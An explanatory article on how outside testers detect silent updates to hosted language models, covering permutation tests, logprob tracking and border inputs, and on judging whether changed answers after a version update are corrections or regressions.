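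Daily swings of this kind can occur without any change in the model. If a model has an even chance of solving 10 of 105 tasks and always gives the same answer on the rest, its daily score will have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With one run a day, nobody can tell such swings from small real changes. An earlier trial in July suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days. That result had outside support, because OpenAI announced changes to the model on July 29, the day after the trial ended.

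Drift can also come in a single large step. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes repeatedly asking GPT models over 18 months to predict the band gap, an electronic property of materials. The accuracy of all the models varied substantially. The largest shift came within one day, November 20, 2024, when OpenAI changed which version the model name pointed to. The typical error changed by nearly half an electronvolt. Someone who tested once before that date and once after would have found a difference but could easily have mistaken it for a gradual trend.

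### A false alarm or a silent update

Small tests can easily suggest silent updates that never happened. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on Anthropic's chatbot website. One database program written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next, and they took this as a sign of a silent change to Anthropic's servers.

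An update could explain the failure. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. But a model that fails a test in one run out of five will still pass five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). They also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so this failure is weak evidence of an update.

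They also wrongly say that the share of GPT-4's programs that worked fell from 52% to 10% "without any version change". Chen and colleagues compared two labelled versions, and the later one's programs were better once the extra text was removed.

### What a drift study needs

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares a drift measurement to a laboratory scale, which has to give the same reading for the same object before anyone trusts it to detect a difference. Together with the failures and successes above, his work suggests the following requirements:

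- **A fixed prompt and fixed settings.** Researchers should save the exact text they send, as Facchini did, and record the temperature and the reasoning effort. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour barely changed even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse as the harmful share grew.
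- **Repeated runs at each date.** The runs should be spread over different hours and days, and researchers should compare the model with itself to see how large a difference arises without any change. They also need enough answers. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% with 80% probability takes about 290 independent answers at each date. A study that finds no drift should state how large a change it could have missed.
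- **A known identifier.** A dated snapshot is necessary to test whether a supposedly fixed model has changed. An alias is suitable for finding out what its users receive, but then a replacement of the model is always a possible explanation. In both cases, researchers should store the model name and any server fingerprint that come back with each answer.
- **Scoring that separates format from substance.** Researchers can score each reply once as delivered and once after removing extra text. Throwing away badly formatted replies can distort the result. In Facchini's tests of the six pitches, Claude broke the required format in 0.73% of replies about founders with minority names and 0.27% of the others, so discarding those replies would have biased the comparison.
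- **Questions with different right answers.** A list of primes needs composites, and a test of refusals needs harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Otherwise a new default answer will look like a gain or loss of ability. Separate scores for each kind of question also help. In a preliminary test by Kaplan, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.
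- **A comparison model.** If a second model gives steady results on the same dates, as GPT-4o did for Kirgis and colleagues, a fault in the test itself becomes less likely. Facchini recommends alternating between models during a run, so that a temporary problem doesn't affect only one of them.

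## How outsiders detect that a model has changed

A model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so one different answer is not evidence of an update. An outside tester has to compare how often the service gives each possible answer now with how often it gave each one before. The tester can't observe these frequencies directly, so they collect a sample of answers from each period and test whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The tester can also compare the service's current answers with those from another company that serves the same model, or from a copy of the model on their own computer if its weights are open.

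### The permutation test

Suppose someone asks a model the same yes-or-no question four times in January and four times in February. All four January answers are "yes" and all four February answers are "no". A permutation test then takes four steps:

1. Choose a number that measures the difference. Here it is the difference between the two months' counts of "yes", which is 4.
2. Put all eight answers in one pile. If the model hasn't changed, the month in which an answer arrived means nothing, and any other division of the pile was just as likely.
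3. Divide the pile into two groups of four in every possible way, and calculate the difference each time. There are 70 ways.
4. Count the divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one. Only 2 of the 70 qualify, the ones that put all the "yes" answers in one group. That share, 2.9%, is the p-value.

By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as evidence of a change. If the model had said "yes" three times in January and once in February, 34 of the 70 divisions would show a difference at least as large, giving a p-value of 49% and almost no evidence of a change. With 20 answers a month, the same proportions (15 and 5) would give a p-value of about 0.4%.

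Larger samples have too many possible divisions to list, so a computer shuffles the pile at random B times. *Compared to What?* (2026) and *Open CDLM* (2026) both calculate the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (B + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1%. *Compared to What?* also points out that a question contributes nothing if every answer in both samples is the same, because shuffling the answers then changes nothing.

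Repeated testing also increases the number of false alarms. Hourly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold.

### Comparing sampled texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text a service returns. In their main experiments, a model continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each, at temperature 1 and for up to 50 tokens. The researchers then counted the positions at which two continuations of the same passage had the same token. Up to a scaling factor, the distance between two sets of texts is

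D = (average matches within set 1) + (average matches within set 2) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If two continuations match at 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same set or different sets, the distance D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If continuations from the same set still match at 12 positions but those from different sets match at only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. A permutation test can show whether a distance that large could be due to chance.

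In simulations, this test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against models with coarser number formats or with a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice. It was much weaker at distinguishing a 16-bit version from the full-precision original.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. For one passage that broke off in the middle of a book title, three continuations from Perplexity all named the same publisher and year, while three from the original weights varied. The paper discloses that co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

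### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Sampled texts carry little information each, so the test needs hundreds of them. Logprobs carry more. In the method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking, the tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. A service that supports logprobs returns them for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The tester repeats the request and averages each token's logprob, because the values fluctuate with the load on the server. The difference between two samples is

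S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens that appear in either sample, and aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average logprobs in the two samples. If a reply leaves out a token, the method fills in the lowest logprob in that reply. Suppose only two tokens appear. One moves from −0.7 to −0.9 and the other from −1.2 to −1.1, so S is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. A permutation test then shows whether this is more than noise.

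A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, and therefore its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, for instance by training it briefly on new conversations, deleting some of its weights or adding noise to them. They applied it to five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC in the table measures how well each method distinguishes altered models from the original (0.5 is chance). The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

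| Method | AUROC | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two methods overlap, so the benchmark doesn't establish that logprob tracking is better overall than a set of algebra questions, though logprob tracking is over 2,000 times cheaper. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model very little.

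#### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Because the method costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could query 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. They had no record of when the models had changed, so they set a strict rule. They compared neighbouring windows of 24 hourly replies and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would have missed many smaller changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

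The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, even though users might expect a host to serve exactly the published weights. This is partly because about 80% of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

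None of the 37 changes affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which the researchers had watched for a combined 6.9 years. That period is too short to show that OpenAI never changes them. If each endpoint changed 0.43 times a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no change. But the average across all companies was 0.86 changes a year, so OpenAI's endpoints were probably steadier than most. The result applies only to the API and to changes large enough to trigger the rule.

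Many services don't return logprobs. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them when asked, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide them. A company can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did on September 24, 2025, when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

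### Inputs on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that achieves almost the same sensitivity from text alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two highest-scored tokens are tied or nearly tied.

The softmax formula shows why such prompts are so sensitive. With two tokens, the probability of the first is

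p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

where d is its lead over the other token and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a tie gives each token 50%. If an update raises the first token's score by just 0.02, its probability jumps to 88%. If the first token had already led by 1, its probability would have been practically 100% before the update and would stay there, so the same update would be invisible. The closer the temperature is to zero, the sharper this contrast becomes.

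In the first of B3IT's two stages, the tester sends hundreds of one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that get more than one answer. These prompts, called border inputs, get different answers because numerical noise on the servers breaks a tie between tokens differently from run to run. If two tied tokens are equally likely to be returned, three tries will reveal both 75% of the time. The tester then sends each border input 50 times to record how often each token appears.

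The second stage is the regular check, in which Chauvin and colleagues sample three answers to each of five border inputs. After a change, the model usually gives the same token every time for a given input. Three identical answers to one input are only weak evidence of a change, since an even tie produces them 25% of the time. If all five inputs are still evenly tied, the chance that every one of them gives three identical answers is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

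On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, a temperature-zero version of model equality testing, reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87.

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% with more prompts and with extra tokens for models that have to reason first. All 131 were cheap endpoints, so the figures may not hold for the most expensive models. Earlier, they had monitored 53 endpoints from a previous list once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them: on January 29, 2026, the company redirected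 requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so after a change the tester has to search for new ones. B3IT also depends on a very low temperature, which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra don't accept.

### What an alarm can mean

Output can change even when the model hasn't. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warned that model equality testing can raise false alarms because companies run the same weights on different serving software. They found large distances between copies of the same model, even when a copy came from a reputable provider. They also sent 100 requests to two small open models with greedy decoding, and the text from commercial services never exactly matched the text from their own computers.

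Such an alarm is correct if the tester claims only that two services behave differently, but false if the tester accuses the provider of serving a different model. Comparing a service with its own past behavior avoids the permanent differences between companies, but a software or hardware upgrade can still trigger an alarm.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a service 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with an earlier set. It adds up the evidence over many rounds to limit the false alarms that repeated testing would otherwise produce. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. In the researchers' own trials, switching the serving software or the model set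 off an alarm in the next round, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 went unnoticed for 18 rounds.

Allowing for such differences makes a test less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studies providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in temperature, default instructions and penalties for repeated words. After the researchers recalibrated model equality testing to tolerate these differences, it had no power with 200 requests to detect a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

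Their own method works because a provider's settings affect every answer, while a substitute model produces individual answers that look wrong. It measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for the batch as a whole, and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged any of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. It detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. It requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

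None of these methods shows whether the answers got better or worse. The distance D and the statistic S have no direction, so an update that corrects an error can set off the same alarm as one that introduces an error. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks and found that the two were only moderately related (R² = 0.39, so one accounted for about 39% of the variation in the other). Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest logprob tracking as a cheap, frequent check that prompts a closer investigation.

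### Anchor sets

A user without logprobs or statistical software can still run an anchor set on a schedule and compare the results, as in Sunkavalli's check with 20 essays. If the questions have known answers, the comparison also shows whether accuracy rose or fell.

If an AI judge gives a chatbot lower scores this month than last, either the chatbot or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) checks the judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the judge also re-scores. If its scores for these items shift by more than its usual noise, the judge has changed.

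*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a set of about 100 items for most purposes, or 30 to 50 when there are few possible labels. It advises researchers to include borderline cases, which are the most sensitive to drift, and to decide in advance how much drift they will accept. But a set with many borderline cases will exaggerate how often an update changes ordinary answers.

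The test questions should also stay private, because a dishonest provider could recognise well-known ones and send only those to the advertised model, as Cai and colleagues describe.

### The null test

An anchor set is useful only if the user knows how much its results vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan measures this with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any observed difference is noise. He ran this test on 40 versions and settings of two open models, with questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% expected by chance.

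Results from an unchanged model can vary widely between runs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) gave a small model the same 40 hard maths and programming problems twice at temperature 0.7. Only 31 problems had the same outcome, right or wrong, in both runs. A user who saw nine outcomes change after an update would therefore have no reason to blame the update.

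Noise also differs greatly between models. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, repeated every condition three times. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. Two single runs with standard deviation σ differ significantly only if the gap between them exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, which is about half a point for GPT-6 Astra and nearly 7 points for Kimi K3 in those conditions.

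A null test run in one sitting can underestimate the noise. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

### The smallest change a test could have missed

"No significant change" can mean that the model is stable or that the test was too weak. Kaplan therefore reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

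The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms at 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. Halving this limit takes four times as many questions.

In his comparisons, this limit ranged from about 3 to 23 percentage points. It was lowest for a model that gave nearly the same answers every time, and highest for a test with only 35 harmful requests. If a model began to comply with one more harmful request in ten, that test would probably not detect the change.

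Comparing the two versions question by question makes an anchor set more sensitive. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that only questions whose result flips between right and wrong carry information about a change in accuracy. If a share f of N questions flips, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately

√(f / N)

With 1,000 questions and 10% of the results flipping, the standard error is 1 point and the minimum detectable change is 2.8 points. If a tester looked only at the two overall scores, both around 50%, and treated them as independent, the calculated standard error would be 2.2 points and the minimum detectable change 6.3 points. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, because they cost money but add nothing to the comparison.

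After a test, the user can also state how large a change the results still allow. Suppose accuracy on an anchor set fell by 1 point, with a standard error of 2 points. The fall isn't significant, and the 90% interval runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 2.3. Kaplan would report that any change is probably no larger than 4.3 points in either direction. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. In his earlier study, Kaplan set the largest acceptable difference at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before collecting any data. He called two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lay within 0.3 points of zero.

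## When an answer changes after an update: correction or regression

A test that detects an update doesn't show whether the new answers are better. Someone who gets opposite answers from last month's and this month's versions of a model has to decide which to believe, often without any way to check. The odds that the new answer is the right one depend mainly on how much more accurate the new version is and how many of its answers changed.

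### The possible outcomes for one question

When a new version replaces an old one, a question with one right answer can have five outcomes:

- Both versions give the right answer.
- Both versions give the same wrong answer.
- The old version is wrong and the new one is right. This is a positive flip, or correction.
- The old version is right and the new one is wrong. This is a negative flip, or regression.
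- Both versions are wrong, but in different ways.

A user who can't check the answers sees only that they differ. The change could be a correction, a regression or one mistake replacing another.

Churn is the share of questions whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It excludes questions where one wrong answer replaces another, so the share of changed answers can be larger than the churn.

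In image recognition, a "negative flip" is an error on an image that the previous model got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, give the example of photo software that makes fewer mistakes after an update but mislabels some old photos it used to get right. They compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. An even split of those differences means that switching from one copy to the other produces 5.2% negative flips. Retraining alone can therefore move errors to different inputs without reducing their number.

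*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) argues that changes from one wrong answer to another matter too, because users may have learned to work around the old model's mistakes. One of its measures therefore counts every question on which the new answer is wrong and differs from the old one.

### The odds that a changed answer is a correction

Let P be the share of questions whose answer changes from wrong to right (a positive flip), N the share that change from right to wrong (a negative flip), and W the share that change from one wrong answer to another. The total share of answers that change is D = P + N + W. Changes between wrong answers don't affect accuracy, so the gain in accuracy is g = P − N.

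If a question has only two options, there is only one wrong answer, so W is zero. Adding D = P + N to g = P − N gives D + g = 2P. The probability that a changed answer is a correction is therefore

P / D = 1/2 + g / (2D)

Suppose accuracy rises by 2 percentage points and 20% of the answers change. Then 11% of all answers are corrections and 9% are regressions, so a changed answer is a correction 55% of the time. If the same gain came from changing only 4% of the answers, 3% would be corrections and 1% regressions, so a changed answer would be a correction 75% of the time. A small gain is much better evidence for a new answer when the update changed few answers.

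With more than two options, the formula becomes

P / D = 1/2 + (g − W) / (2D)

Suppose that, of the 20% of answers that changed, 4 percentage points went from one wrong answer to another. With the same 2-point gain in accuracy, 9 points are corrections and 7 are regressions. When an answer changes, the new one is therefore right 45% of the time, the old one 35%, and neither 20%. The new answer is still more likely to be right than the old one, but it is wrong 55% of the time.

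If the two versions answer a share D of the questions differently, their error rates must add up to at least D, as with two runs of one version. In the example with two options, the old version must be wrong on at least 11% of the questions and the new one on at least 9%.

A user can apply this limit without knowing any of the right answers, as long as the right answers didn't change between the two dates. For example, if the two versions answer 30 of 100 questions differently, they can't both be 95% accurate on the full set.

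The formula also works for single answers, where some of the changes are only run-to-run variation. This variation increases D but not g, which moves the odds closer to 50%.

### Corrections and regressions in older models

*Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (Lai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks with two options, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The tests used by Echterhoff and colleagues included questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two possible solutions. Both studies report accuracy and negative flips, and the other columns in the table can be calculated from those figures.

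| Update | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Corrections among changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base to BERT-large | Film reviews | +1.1 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 60% |
| BERT-base to ELECTRA-base | Film reviews | +3.0 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 74% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Everyday tasks | −0.1 | 11.5% | 11.6% | 50% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Everyday tasks | +4.1 | 10.3% | 6.2% | 62% |
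| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | Everyday tasks | +15.6 | 23.4% | 7.8% | 75% |

From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy barely changed, but 23% of the answers did, and when the two versions conflicted, the newer answer was about as likely to be right as the older one. Even in the update with the largest accuracy gain in the table, one in four changed answers was a regression. When Lai and colleagues moved from BERT-base to BERT-large, around 30% to 40% of the new model's errors were ones the old model hadn't made.

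Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised a new image model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially where the old model had been right. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of the images, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. Lai and colleagues ran the old and new models together and trained a small network to set the weight given to each. This removed 62% of the negative flips on average.

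MUSCLE, which Echterhoff and colleagues developed, needs only one model after training. It trains a small add-on for the new model. Where the add-on predicts wrongly during training, it learns to imitate the old version, and elsewhere it learns to imitate the new one. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, this cut the negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 by about 40%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the reduction reflects fewer errors overall. The method did little for updates with a large gain in accuracy, and between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2 it slightly increased the negative flips on the same test.

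All these methods require access to the model's training, so they are no help to customers of a commercial service.

### Measuring change over repeated runs

When each version answers a question once, a changed answer may be only run-to-run variation. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each version 2,000 exam questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The questions had up to ten options and were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

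To identify real changes, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient has improved by more than the test's measurement error. For each question,

index = (p_new − p_old) / S

where p is the share of the ten runs that were right. S is the error to expect in the difference:

S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SEM is the standard error of measurement, SD is the standard deviation of p across all questions, and r is the reliability, which Cacioli estimated by comparing one half of the runs with the other. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

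Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Answers improved on 306 questions, or 55% of those that changed, and worsened on 254. For half of the questions that changed, the number of right answers out of ten shifted by at least nine.

Cacioli then ran a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles of the version labels. The 95th percentile was 299 changes in each direction, so the 306 improvements exceeded it and the 254 deteriorations did not. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes would give almost exactly the same threshold, so the procedure seems to test only whether one direction outnumbers the other. Improvements and deteriorations can't both make up significantly more than half of the changes, so the result doesn't show that the deteriorations were noise.

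The results for Llama are harder to interpret because the paper's counts are inconsistent. Some passages imply 426 changed questions, with 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, while others imply 591, with 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations. The paper reports that improvements and deteriorations both exceeded the chance threshold of 229, but that threshold fits the total of 426, and neither 220 nor 206 exceeds it.

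The index also uses the same S for every question, which is a weakness on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. For both pairs, a difference of two right answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If both versions have an even chance of getting a question right, their results will differ by at least that much about half the time by chance alone. Cacioli acknowledges that a single S is a simplification, but reports finding even more changes with separate values by difficulty. Chance can't explain most of the changes in Qwen, since 84% of them were shifts of at least four out of ten.

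Cacioli also took one greedy answer per question from each Llama version. The result flipped on 329 questions, but 83 of these (25%) had no reliable change over ten runs. Of the 425 questions that did have a reliable change, the result did not flip on 179 (42%). The 25% is a share of the flips, not of the unchanged questions as the abstract says. Only about 5% of the unchanged questions flipped. Both error rates are measured against the index, so they share its weakness on uncertain questions.

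Qwen 3 improved overall, including in economics, physics and psychology, but it got worse in law, with only 0.8 improvements for every deterioration. A reliable change on a law question was therefore an improvement about 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics, where about 40% of reliable changes were improvements.

### Flips between frontier models in 2026

Most research on flips covers small models, but *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured flips in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, for a total of 135,000 answers. The questions came from the benchmarks SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following detailed instructions).

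Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed only if the chance of a right answer had shifted by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions improved | Questions worsened | Improvements among changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 62% |
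| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 67% |
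| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 44% |

Every comparison included both improvements and declines, and results changed on 12% to 24% of the questions. Noise can't account for this, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the individual results between versions, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

The next update reversed some changes. On the mathematics questions, 23% of answers changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol. *ContractBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports a similar reversal. GPT-5.1 used wrong values more often than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 used them less often than GPT-5.1.

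Formatting explains nearly all of the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 on the instruction benchmark. Sol scored 3.9 points lower under a stricter scoring program, but only 0.04 points lower under one that tolerated small differences in format.

These rates probably overstate how much an update changes ordinary answers. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models often answered the same question correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, and rejected easier ones. They also tested the models one after another, so a temporary problem with OpenAI's service could have affected just one of them.

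#### What a single conflict reveals

Xu and Wu also picked one answer per model at random for each question, to imitate a user who asks each version once. Across all nine comparisons, the answer changed from wrong to right 221 times and from right to wrong 175 times. They then checked these changes against all 50 runs.

| Result over 50 runs | Flips from wrong to right | Flips from right to wrong |
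|---|---|---|
| Reliable improvement | 120 | 8 |
| Reliable deterioration | 10 | 87 |
| Practically no change | 25 | 26 |
| Unclear | 66 | 54 |
| Total | 221 | 175 |

About half of the flips (52%) reflected a reliable change in the same direction. About half of the questions that had reliably changed showed no flip in the single answers.

Rerunning both versions shows whether a change is real, but not whether it is for the better. Of the single flips, 56% went from wrong to right, and the same share of the reliable changes were improvements.

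A clear improvement between versions can still be small compared with run-to-run variation. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), another test of agents, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on 62.9% of general tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so on 60.2%. But on another 21.4% of the tasks, Sol succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

### When the changed model is a judge

Search companies and researchers use language models to grade how relevant a text is to a search query. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested whether newer model versions grade better when the instructions stay the same. The study used several generations of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama at temperature zero, and compared each grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, with a human grade.

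The same update could raise or lower agreement with the human grades, depending on the prompt. On the 2019 data, the change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with UMBRELA, a prompt that asks for a grade directly. With EXAM, which has the model rate how well a text answers a list of questions about the query, exact agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% for this update with UMBRELA, and describe it as the loss of over a quarter of the old model's correct judgments. Given their accuracy figures, however, the rate must be a share of all grades. GPT-4o mini matched the human grade about 58% of the time, so GPT-5 mini lost nearly half of those matches. Only about 7% of all grades went from wrong to right. When a grade changed between right and wrong, the new grade was right only about one time in five.

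Llama shows the opposite pattern. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the UMBRELA grades from right to wrong and 21.8% from wrong to right, so the new grade was right in about three quarters of these flips. Yu and colleagues present the 21.8% as the loss from going back to the older model, since those same grades would then turn from right to wrong.

Updates within a generation usually changed less. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of the UMBRELA grades went from right to wrong. Some of those changes may be run-to-run variation. Three repeats with the Gemini Flash models produced almost identical overall accuracy, but individual grades could still have changed between repeats.

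To find out why grades got worse, Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini models in 11,787 regressions. It attributed 31% of the UMBRELA regressions to too much weight on a single keyword or detail. With EXAM, the most common cause (33%) was an overly strict standard that gave marginally relevant texts a 0. In another 18% of the EXAM cases, the reasoning was sound but the final score contradicted it. A user who read the explanation in those cases could have noticed the error without knowing the right grade.

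The evidence for these causes is limited. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study, and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand. The human grade may also be open to dispute when a text is only marginally relevant.

### Signals that predict a regression

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs that a new answer is a regression. They studied five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and took one greedy answer per question from each version. The questions covered multiple-choice knowledge, mathematics and programming.

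The simplest signal of whether a changed answer is a correction or a regression is the new version's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other signals compare the two versions. One, which Sheng and Lu call likelihood drift, is how much more probable the new answer is under the new version than under the old one.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new version's low confidence was the best predictor of a regression, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85 (0.5 is chance). On programming and harder mathematics, likelihood drift and a related measure often added useful information, presumably because a fluent program can contain an error anywhere. No signal worked best for every task and update.

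These results cover only questions that the old version answered correctly, and selecting those questions requires knowing the right answers. On all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of low confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new version is also unsure about questions that neither version can answer. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less. On one programming test, for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, though that test had just 26 regressions.

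The old version's confidence helps even less. On MMLU-Pro, regressions were concentrated among questions the old version had been unsure about, but on the programming tests that link was weak, and for some updates absent.

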